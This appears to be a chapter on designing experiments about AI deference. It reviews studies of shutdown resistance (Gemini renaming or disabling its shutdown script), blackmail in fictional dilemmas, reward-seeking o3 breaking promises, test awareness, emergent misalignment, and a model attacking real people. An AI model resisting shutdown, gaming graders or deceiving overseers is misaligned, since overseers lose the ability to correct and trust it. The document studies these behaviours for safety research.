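If the delay has a 90% chance of appearing under each explanation, the fraction is 1, and ten repetitions leave the odds unchanged. Repetition makes it more certain that the delay is real but provides no evidence about its cause.

A better test is to teach viewers to say the neutral word when they see the vulgar one, and the reverse.

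| Word on the screen | Word the viewer says | Prediction if perception is slow | Prediction if the viewer hesitates to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Vulgar | Vulgar | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Vulgar | Neutral | 80 ms | 50 ms |
| Neutral | Vulgar | 50 ms | 80 ms |

If the delay still depends on the word on the screen, hesitation cannot explain it. But vulgar words are also rarer in print, and people may be slower to recognise any rare word. That explanation predicts the same results as slow perception, so the experimenter would also need to test rare neutral words.

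*Converging operations revisited* (Proffitt and Bertenthal, 1990) discusses the same strategy for research on infants, who cannot report what they see. Language models can answer questions about themselves, but Kocielnik and colleagues found that their answers are often a poor guide to what they do.

### Five versions of a shutdown test

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which changed one shutdown test in several ways. Palisade Research, where Schlatter and colleagues ran their shutdown experiment, had earlier reported that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being warned that a shutdown message might appear and told to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same less often. The DeepMind team wanted to know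 whether a drive to survive or something more ordinary caused this behaviour.

They built a similar environment in which Gemini ran a command called next_task to get each mathematics problem and was to submit all its answers at the end. The shutdown notice came with the third problem, so if Gemini complied by running the command again, it could not submit its answers.

The researchers counted Gemini as compliant only if its next action was to run the command. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure, so a model that looked through some files and then complied would fail the DeepMind test but not Palisade's. Each version of the test had 1,000 episodes.

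| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message might come and that Gemini must comply | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that this took precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model would replace Gemini, which would be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with the shutdown after the task | 100% |

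The researchers also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 samples of any version. The true failure rate is probably below 0.3% when there are no failures in 1,000 episodes, and below 0.6% when there are none in 500. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted that a much larger sample might contain some failures, and that resistance could return in a modified environment.

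### What each change rules out

Gemini's most notable actions were trying to submit its answers early, save its results or read the scripts, so the 7% figure does not mean that it fought its shutdown in 93% of episodes. In this version, nobody had told Gemini to accept a shutdown, so the result is weak evidence about deference. It is compatible with a drive to survive, a wish to finish the task, and confusion about what to do.

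The advance warning raised compliance to 84%, which is evidence against a drive so strong that instructions make little difference. It also shows that Gemini could recognise the message and act on it. The other explanations remained possible. In the 16% of episodes where Gemini still failed to comply, its actions included listing files, trying to read the scripts, and trying to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. Its written reasoning in these episodes always mentioned a need to complete the task, or at least to avoid losing its progress.

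The researchers inferred from this that the prompt had not made clear to Gemini which instruction came first. When they told Gemini that shutdown took precedence, compliance rose from 84% to 100%, so if Gemini had a drive to survive, it was too weak to override a clear order. But the new prompt also told Gemini to keep running next_task, because the researchers had noticed that it sometimes ran nothing, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Correcting this mistake may account for some of the rise. Testing the two clarifications separately would show how much each contributed.

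Perhaps Gemini complied only because it regarded the shutdown as a harmless interruption. If so, compliance should have fallen when it learned that it would be wiped and replaced, but it did not. However, Gemini may not have believed the threat, and compliance was already so high that a modest effect would have been invisible. Suppose, using the logistic formula from the discussion of single gaps, that the clear order exceeds the pressure against it by 8. Gemini would then fail to comply about 0.3 times in 1,000 episodes. If the threat adds 1 to the pressure, it would fail about 0.9 times, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The threat would have been a more sensitive test in the version with 84% compliance, where the same addition would reduce compliance to 66%.

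Moving the shutdown to the end of the task was a more independent test because it changed the situation and left out the statement about precedence. A model that avoids shutdown for its own sake has as much reason to do so after finishing its work as before, yet Gemini always complied. This is evidence against any substantial drive of that kind, though Gemini could still have a tendency to avoid shutdown only while it has a task to protect.

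The two ways of removing the conflict are stronger evidence together than either is alone. If Gemini had just been responding to the phrase about precedence, it should not have complied fully in the version without that phrase. If it had complied only because the shutdown came late, it should not have complied fully when the shutdown came early. A conflict between finishing the task and accepting shutdown explains both results.

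However, both results would also fit if Gemini took the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. It could then infer from a statement about priorities which solution the setter wanted, and it would no longer see a shutdown after the last answer as an obstacle. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro itself classify the reasoning that followed the notice, and people checked a sample of its classifications. Among the episodes in which the model failed to comply, it wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of those without a warning and 89% of those with one.

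The percentage rose partly because there were fewer failures in total. Gemini raised the possibility of a hidden challenge in about a third of the 930 failures without the warning (about 307) and in 89% of the 160 failures with it (about 142), so the warning more than halved the number of these failures. It reduced the other failures far more, from about 623 to about 18. The warning may have resolved the conflict when Gemini took the situation at face value, leaving mainly the failures in which it treated the situation as a puzzle. These percentages cover only the failures, though. If Gemini raised the possibility of a hidden challenge just as often when it complied, that suspicion would not explain why it failed.

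Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which did not eliminate resistance. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment, it was less effective than the wording they had written. They concluded that models are very sensitive to how people instruct them. Both teams found large increases in compliance, which is evidence against a strong and robust drive to survive. The results do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

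### An order can outweigh a tendency

A commenter on the write-up objected to explaining the results by ambiguity. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so a capable system can work out that it should avoid shutdown whatever its task is. Researchers call an aim that serves so many goals *instrumentally convergent*. On the commenter's account, Gemini followed this reasoning but gave more weight to an explicit order, so its compliance showed that the tendency could be overridden, not that it was absent. The commenter also expected each such order to affect only one behaviour, so a prompt that stopped a model from preventing its own shutdown might not stop it from reporting its users to the government.

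One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two tendencies. In the narrow one, a model tries to avoid a shutdown because it sees that the shutdown would prevent it from completing its task. In the general one, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override the inclination. The narrow tendency and ordinary obedience were enough to explain every result. The researcher concluded that this environment gave little evidence for a general tendency, but did not claim to have ruled one out.

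The commenter replied that the distinction made little difference to the danger. If a model concludes anew in each conversation that it should stay switched on, it will resist shutdown in many conversations without having any lasting goal of surviving. The researcher considered the distinction crucial because, if the goals that cause resistance come from the prompt, a developer can use the prompt to add a constraint that overrides them. A goal that the model carries from one situation to another would be much harder to control.

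The commenter is right that an order can override a tendency without removing it. Gemini complied without any statement about precedence when the shutdown came after the task, but this does not settle the dispute either, because the narrow tendency predicts compliance when nothing remains to protect. Both sides can explain all five versions, and they disagree mainly about what an instruction must mention to work.

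Another exchange suggested a way to test this. A commenter predicted that a general instruction, such as one to obey the user's intent, would not stop the resistance, and that the prompt would have to name the behaviour. The respondent agreed, but thought the reason was that Gemini would not know what the user intended in so strange a situation. A test could avoid this problem by telling Gemini that messages arriving during the task take priority over it, without mentioning shutdown. Gemini should then comply if ambiguity causes the resistance, but still resist if each unwanted behaviour needs its own prohibition.

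People in the discussion also disagreed about how ambiguous the prompt with the advance warning was. One compared it to a mathematics quiz in which the student must let go of the pen if somebody comes to take it. A student who hid the pen could hardly claim the instructions were unclear. The researchers thought it was more like an escape room. A player who finds a key and then hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early may well assume the announcement is part of the game.

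Evidence for a more general tendency would have to come from situations with no task at stake. A commenter pointed to Anthropic's experiments with fictional companies, in which most models used blackmail when threatened with replacement, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement supposedly had the same priorities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that covers these experiments, rates self-preservation as only weakly plausible. The models sometimes reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own, and the scenarios made a harmful act the only way to preserve their goals. The results could therefore reflect problem-solving under artificially limited options.

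### Later models and signed orders

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven later models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They took 150 recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted one of six requests to stop, and observed what the model did next. Testing every combination on all seven models gave 63,000 tests. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with an agent.

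The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from the trusted operator. This addresses the possibility, which the DeepMind study did not examine, that a model may ignore an order because it doubts who sent it. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues' breakdown implies that a model confirmed the signature and still did not stop in about 300 of the 63,000 tests. Doubt about the sender cannot easily explain those cases. In one of them, the model Kimi K3 verified the request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was still "unsubmitted".

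That is the same conflict between task and shutdown that Rajamanoharan and Nanda found. In line with their explanation, the models failed least often when they were told that the task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to finish. But the conflict is not the only influence, because on SWE-chat the models failed almost as rarely when they were told of a human overseer's emergency halt and the task was not cancelled (0.4%, against 0.3% with cancellation). Some failures were also not cases of resistance. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

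Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without a way to check the sender. This changed the pattern of failures for two of the models.

| Failed to stop | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, no signature check | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no signature check | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, signature check | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, signature check | 3.6% | 8.5% |

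Without the check, the measured rates form a crossover, although the two models' margins of error on SWE-bench overlap slightly. An evaluator might infer that each kind of work has a separate mechanism for stopping. With the check, both models failed more often on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, so their gaps no longer ran in opposite directions, though each model still did better than the other on one benchmark. Doubt about the sender probably explains many of Qwen's failures. The most common reason models gave for not stopping on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious, and most of those responses came from Qwen. The comparison calls for some caution because the runs without the check tested each request at one point in each recording instead of ten.

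In a further test, the researchers hid a request to stop inside files and query results. The models should have ignored it, because anyone could have planted it there, and they again had no signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Gemini's failure rate on the genuine requests, 4.0% on Terminal-Bench without the check, may therefore be low partly because it tends to stop at any text that resembles an order.

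Fable 5 had a different pattern. On Terminal-Bench it failed to stop in 23.0% of tests without the check and 0.0% with it, and it obeyed almost none of the planted orders. General reluctance to stop would explain the failures without the check and the response to planted orders, but not the 0.0% with the check. General readiness to obey would explain only the 0.0%. The best explanation of all three results is that Fable 5's response depended on whether it had reason to trust the sender. Qwen also ignored the planted orders, but it failed to stop on 11.7% of genuine orders even when it could check them, so general reluctance may still explain part of its behaviour.

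### When the model suspects a test

Running different tests cannot rule out an explanation that predicts the same results in all of them. One such explanation for the results of many shutdown tests is that the model suspects it is being tested and behaves accordingly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 on its pre-release tests of AI models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the episodes of one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

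A model can consider that it may be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic's own audits looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped what it did, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without an estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside the tests.

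One test is to vary the suspicion directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a programming environment that tempted models to cheat. A line added at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With this line, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and tentative, and it measured cheating rather than deference. The line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well.

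In that experiment, telling the model about a test improved its behaviour. In the DeepMind study, Gemini often failed to comply when it suspected that the notice was part of a challenge. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that suspicion consistently makes a model look either more or less deferential than it is.

Suspicion is also a doubtful excuse for bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident during an AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence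 of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same standard, Gemini's thoughts about a hidden puzzle do not make its attempts to disable the shutdown script harmless, although they do make those attempts weaker evidence of a wish to survive.

Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues' outside judges found tests made from real developers' conversations significantly less recognisable than tests made from benchmarks. Qwen's rate of failing to stop was higher in these conversations than on SWE-bench (6.1% against 0.9%), and DeepSeek's was lower (1.7% against 3.6%). The conversations differ from the benchmarks in many other ways, so suspicion of being tested may have had little to do with either change.

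An evaluator could run both conditions with and without telling the model it is being tested, to isolate the effect of test recognition on a gap in deference. The invented figures below show what the result might look like if a model recognised condition A as a test but not condition B.

| | Defers in A | Defers in B |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 95% | 60% |
| Announcement of a test | 96% | 94% |

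The announcement changes almost nothing in A, where the model already suspected a test, and nearly closes the gap in B. A third version, with an unrelated line of the same length, would show whether any extra sentence has this effect. If the gap stays at 35 points in all three versions, suspicion is a less likely cause.

This design fails if the model already suspects that every version is a test, as some models may, given the 96% figure. Announcing the test then adds no suspicion, and more tests of the same kind are no more informative than more vulgar words were in the perception experiment. Another option is to change the model's training and keep the test fixed, because the suspicion may then affect both versions of the model about equally.

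## Changing the training: which behaviours move together

A developer can copy a language model's weights, train each copy on different data and compare the results. A neuropsychologist cannot do the equivalent, which would mean copying a healthy person and injuring each copy differently. The model's copies start out identical, so universality holds before the training. The developer also chooses the change instead of relying on accidental injuries, and can test the model beforehand, whereas few patients have taken a memory test before their injury.

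### Training in one condition and testing in both

In the simplest design, a developer trains one copy of a model to defer in condition A and another to defer in condition B, then tests both copies in both conditions. A third copy gets the same amount of training on something unrelated, because any further training can alter behaviour. Compared with the third copy, the other two might show any of the following patterns.

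| Pattern | What it suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy defers more, but only in its own condition | A and B have separate mechanisms | Each copy learned to respond to a surface cue in its own data |
| Both copies defer more in both conditions | A and B share a mechanism | Each dataset changed two mechanisms at once |
| Training in A helps in both conditions, but training in B helps only in B | The data for A taught something more general | Deference in A was already too high for training in B to raise it much |
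| Each copy defers more in its own condition and less in the other | Training shifts the balance between two policies | One variable raises deference in one condition and lowers it in the other |

Barzdukas and colleagues' Alice and Bob models produced the last pattern in the table even though both conditions contained the same questions, so the patterns don't establish mechanisms by themselves. Identical training runs can also produce quite different models, so each kind of training needs to be run several times.

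A copy trained on the same prompts with harmless answers is a stricter control than a copy with unrelated training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studied thirteen datasets that make models misbehave, and used this stricter control for twelve of them. The control copies hardly misbehaved more than the original models, so the prompts alone could not explain why those twelve datasets cause misbehaviour.

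The choice of scale affects how much a change in one condition seems to carry over to the other. Suppose training in A raises deference from 60% to 90% in A and from 90% to 96% in B. In percentage points, B improved only a fifth as much as A. Domingues and colleagues instead divide a change by the room left for it. If *r* is the rate before training and *r*′ the rate after, the change is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

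By this measure, A improved by 0.75 and B by 0.6, so most of the improvement carried over.

### Ethical dilemmas and ethical advice

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training intended to prevent blackmail and other harmful actions. Claude 4 models had sometimes chosen such actions in Anthropic's experiments, which presented the AI with ethical dilemmas at fictional companies. The researchers averaged the rate of harmful actions over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

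Their most obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. In one version, the AI in the examples did not take the harmful option. In another, it also explained its ethical reasons. The researchers also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

| Additional training | Harmful actions in the tests |
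|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The researchers also ran automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not improve the results. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of dilemmas.

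This is a single dissociation. One kind of training changed behaviour in the dilemmas but not in the audits, while the other changed both. A double dissociation would also need training that improved behaviour in the audits without changing it in the dilemmas. Because the advice improved both, the experiment provides little evidence that the model has one mechanism for dilemmas and another for everything else.

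The similar dilemmas more likely taught the model a narrow cue. All of them gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, so the model could learn to behave well whenever it recognised that kind of story. A simpler explanation is that both datasets strengthened a single disposition, but then two models with the same rate in the dilemmas should also do equally well in the audits. This objection isn't conclusive, because both rates were close to zero, where the tests could easily miss a difference in the disposition's strength.

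Other results from the same study suggest that the model depended on cues. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to such chats, models improved faster on the dilemmas during training, even though the tools were useless for the users' requests.

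Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model is in a situation its safety training does not cover, it relies on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction. To test this, they trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on invented documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, but the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models had received only a little chat training, so the 65% is not comparable with the 22% in the table. In a smaller Claude model, training on the constitution also improved audit results, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

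The content of the advice mattered as well as its form. In the last step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. The researchers conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how their methods work.

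### Does the reason do the work?

Anton de la Fuente and Arthur Conmy ran a much simpler experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) to test whether a stated reason helps a behaviour spread. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put a box around the final answer to mathematics questions, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts.

| Sentence added to the training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
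|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

With examples alone, the model learned boxing as a habit for mathematics. Adding one sentence was enough to extend the habit to answers such as gift ideas, so the initial difference doesn't show that boxing a sum and boxing a gift idea need separate mechanisms. The sentence seems to work partly because the model tends to box its answers once it has written that it does. Starting its response with that sentence also made boxing more likely.

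The neutral sentence never mentions boxes, yet it produced most of the same effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy do not know why. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. Good transfer after training with reasons therefore does not prove that the model has understood the reasons. An equivalent check on *Teaching Claude Why* would replace the ethical reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length.

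An evaluator must also check that the test measures what the training was for. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, trained a very small model on examples of careful, self-critical answers. The model learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told its first answer was wrong, it recovered only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original model. A test that counted such phrases would have suggested that training to accept correction had carried over, even though the model had not become better at recovering from mistakes.

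### Separating two motives

A model may accept correction because its developers want it to, or because it expects a higher score for doing so. In training, the two motives normally produce the same behaviour, since developers try to reward what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's responses.

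The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If *f* is one of the two styles, the measure is

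gap = P(*f* when the grader prefers *f* and the leadership does not) − P(*f* when the leadership prefers *f* and the grader does not).

The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the leadership. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might have treated them as false or as part of a test.

Teaching each copy about only one party did not work. The longer paper on the experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the documents said only that European law preferred a certain style, the model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, so it adopted the style, still aiming to please the leadership. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks this inference.

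The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader and the leadership, one each. It correctly identified all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users. The exception suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable than the sign of a single gap.

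The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, how much the versions favoured one over the other changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, so it may not hold for every kind of work.

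Another experiment used documents about honesty. To complete a programming task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then use it anyway.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under one set of beliefs as under the other, while the early version's were only about twice as high. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

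The early version's results also show why the researchers needed both copies. Training on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below the original rate, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. If the researchers had trained only the copy whose grader rewarded completion, they would have seen promise-breaking fall and might have concluded that the model was defying the grader.

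The experiment separates two influences on a decision, but these need not come from two mechanisms. A single policy could estimate what each party wants and give the grader more weight. The experiment did not test shutdown, but the same design would suit it. One copy of the model would learn that the grader rewards finishing the task while the developers want the model to stop when told, and the other would learn the reverse. If a model stopped only when it believed that the grader rewarded stopping, its deference in ordinary tests would be a poor predictor of its behaviour without a grader.

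### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The experiments on dilemmas and boxes looked for behaviours that failed to change together, but a 2025 finding attracted attention because behaviours did change together. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

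Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this framing largely removed the broad misbehaviour. Since the code was nearly identical, the misbehaviour seemed to depend on the intention the code implied. In Nadaf's own small experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, however, the copies trained on the course material gave harmful answers at least as often as the others (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%).

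Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it inconsistent in open models. They trained each of twelve open models on insecure code twice. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more broadly misaligned both times. Three others did so once.

They also saved the models at intervals during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of the 40 steps, before any significant sign of broad misbehaviour. Across the seven runs in which the effect appeared, the average at the last save before such signs was also 93%. Writing insecure code and misbehaving in general were associated at the end of training, but a model's coding could change a great deal with no detectable change in its general behaviour.

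Different kinds of misbehaviour can change separately. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, measured on the scale that adjusts for how much room a score has left to change. For example, training on insecure code and training on bad mathematics both produced an average score of zero on the original questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 after the insecure code and deception rose by 0.31 after the bad mathematics.

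Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The overall score was still a useful measure of a model's average change, with a correlation of 0.84. A lack of change can also be misleading. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed after any of the training, possibly because the training method adjusted only part of its unusual architecture.

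The unevenness is partly predictable before training begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to predict, from models' internal activity on the test questions, how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after narrow training. The pattern of misbehaviour therefore depends on the model's existing structure as well as on the new data.

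### Why a joint change is weak evidence

A single injury often damages neighbouring brain areas, but training can change two separate behaviours together wherever they lie in the model, because it adjusts a very large number of weights at once.

Suppose a small amount of training changes weight *i* by *δ*ᵢ. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the sensitivities of deference in A and B to that weight. The changes in deference are then approximately

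ΔA = Σ *a*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ and ΔB = Σ *b*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ.

Both sums can be positive even if the two behaviours have no weights in common. If A depends only on weight 1 and B only on weight 2, training that increases both weights will raise deference in both conditions. A different dataset might increase only weight 1 and so change only A. If every *b*ᵢ is the same multiple of *a*ᵢ, no small change can affect one behaviour without affecting the other. A single dataset that changes A but not B therefore rules out this complete overlap, but a dataset that changes both cannot establish it.

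Surprising joint changes are also easy to produce. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets, each of which induced one of eight behaviours unrelated to its topic, such as resisting shutdown. Most of the search methods produced datasets of only about 150 examples. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets identified the side effect 63% of the time, where chance was 50%, and a leading language model did so 86% of the time. The searches selected datasets for their side effects, so the collection doesn't show how common such effects are in ordinary training. But it would be strange to conclude that a dataset's topic shares a mechanism with resistance to shutdown just because training on that dataset induced the resistance.

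Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of emergent misalignment that correspond to this problem. In one, the model infers from the bad examples what kind of author it is supposed to be, and this single change affects its answers on every subject. In the other, the training happens to change parts of the model that also serve unrelated behaviours.

To test the first explanation, Nadaf found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one before any harmful training. Blocking this pattern throughout the training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. This is better evidence that the behaviours share something than the fact that they changed together. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the block may have prevented it from learning from that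 data at all.

Two behaviours can also seem to disappear together when one of them has only become harder to find. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, examined several common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as further training on harmless data. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), these remedies hid the misbehaviour from general tests, but prompts that resembled the original training still produced it. If a developer removes resistance in condition A and it also seems to vanish in B, they should therefore retest B with prompts that resemble the data that caused the resistance.

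An association is more convincing if it holds across many kinds of training. If twenty unrelated datasets all changed deference in both A and B, and the results fell on one rising curve in a state-trace plot, separate mechanisms could explain this only if they changed together every time. A single dataset that changed deference in A but not in B would be stronger evidence against a shared mechanism than another joint change would be for it.

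### Tracing a failure to its training data

When training unintentionally changes a behaviour, developers may be able to find the examples responsible. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called TURF. The title refers to how developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. A collection may also have an accidental feature, such as unusually formal wording, which the model learns to treat as a cue.

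TURF begins with a prompt and a bad response. Another language model has already listed ten features of every prompt in the training data and ten of every response. The tool then works in four steps:

1. It picks out the features that make the response bad.
2. It finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data.
3. It counts which features are most common in the prompts that went with them.
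4. It reports the most common one that the failing prompt also has.

Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had asked for. The tool traced this to the collections of programming examples, which contained much of the formal language in the training data. For instance, about 85% of the training prompts with the word "elucidate" came from a single programming collection.

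In another failure, closer to one of deference, the model contradicted users who were right. When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he had not invented it. Its training data included about 250 questions with a false assumption, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, for which the correct response was to reject the assumption. The model had apparently learned to reject any question in this form.

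A match between a failure and some training examples is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Models trained on fewer examples of rejected inventions rejected real ones less often. Adding correctly answered questions about real inventions also reduced the error. In every case the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the error could be reduced without removing the correct behaviour.

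The 250 examples were part of a collection of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users in various ways. Leaving out the rest of that collection lowered the general rate at which models rejected true facts. The question form and a broader readiness to contradict people had therefore both contributed to this mistake.

A developer could investigate a gap in deference in the same way. Suppose a model ignores legitimate orders to stop whenever they sound urgent, and the tool traces this to examples in which the model rightly refuses urgent requests from fraudsters. The developer could train one copy without those examples and, for another, add examples of urgent orders from the real operator. If either copy obeyed the operator and still refused the fraudsters, the original model had probably learned the wrong cue. The developer would need to take both copies through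 full training, because Murray and colleagues removed data only from the stage in which models imitate examples, and found early signs that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen what a model learns there.

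## Changing the model's internals: ablation and steering

Ablation and steering are the closest counterparts to a brain lesion because, unlike retraining, they change a chosen part of a trained model without teaching it anything new. Researchers can also reverse the change, which surgeons cannot do with a lesion, and try another site in the same model.

### How the two methods work

A language model processes text in a series of layers. It keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. The final total determines the *logit*, or score, of each possible next token.

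To ablate a part such as an attention head, a researcher replaces the part's output before it reaches later layers, then measures the model's behaviour again. The replacement may be zeros, the part's average output, or its output on an unrelated text.

Steering usually takes four steps:

1. Collect examples that show the behaviour (*D*⁺) and comparable examples that do not (*D*⁻).
2. Record the residual stream *h* at a chosen layer for every example.
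3. Subtract one average from the other: *w* = mean of *h* over *D*⁺ − mean of *h* over *D*⁻.
4. While the model writes, replace *h* with *h* + *αw*.

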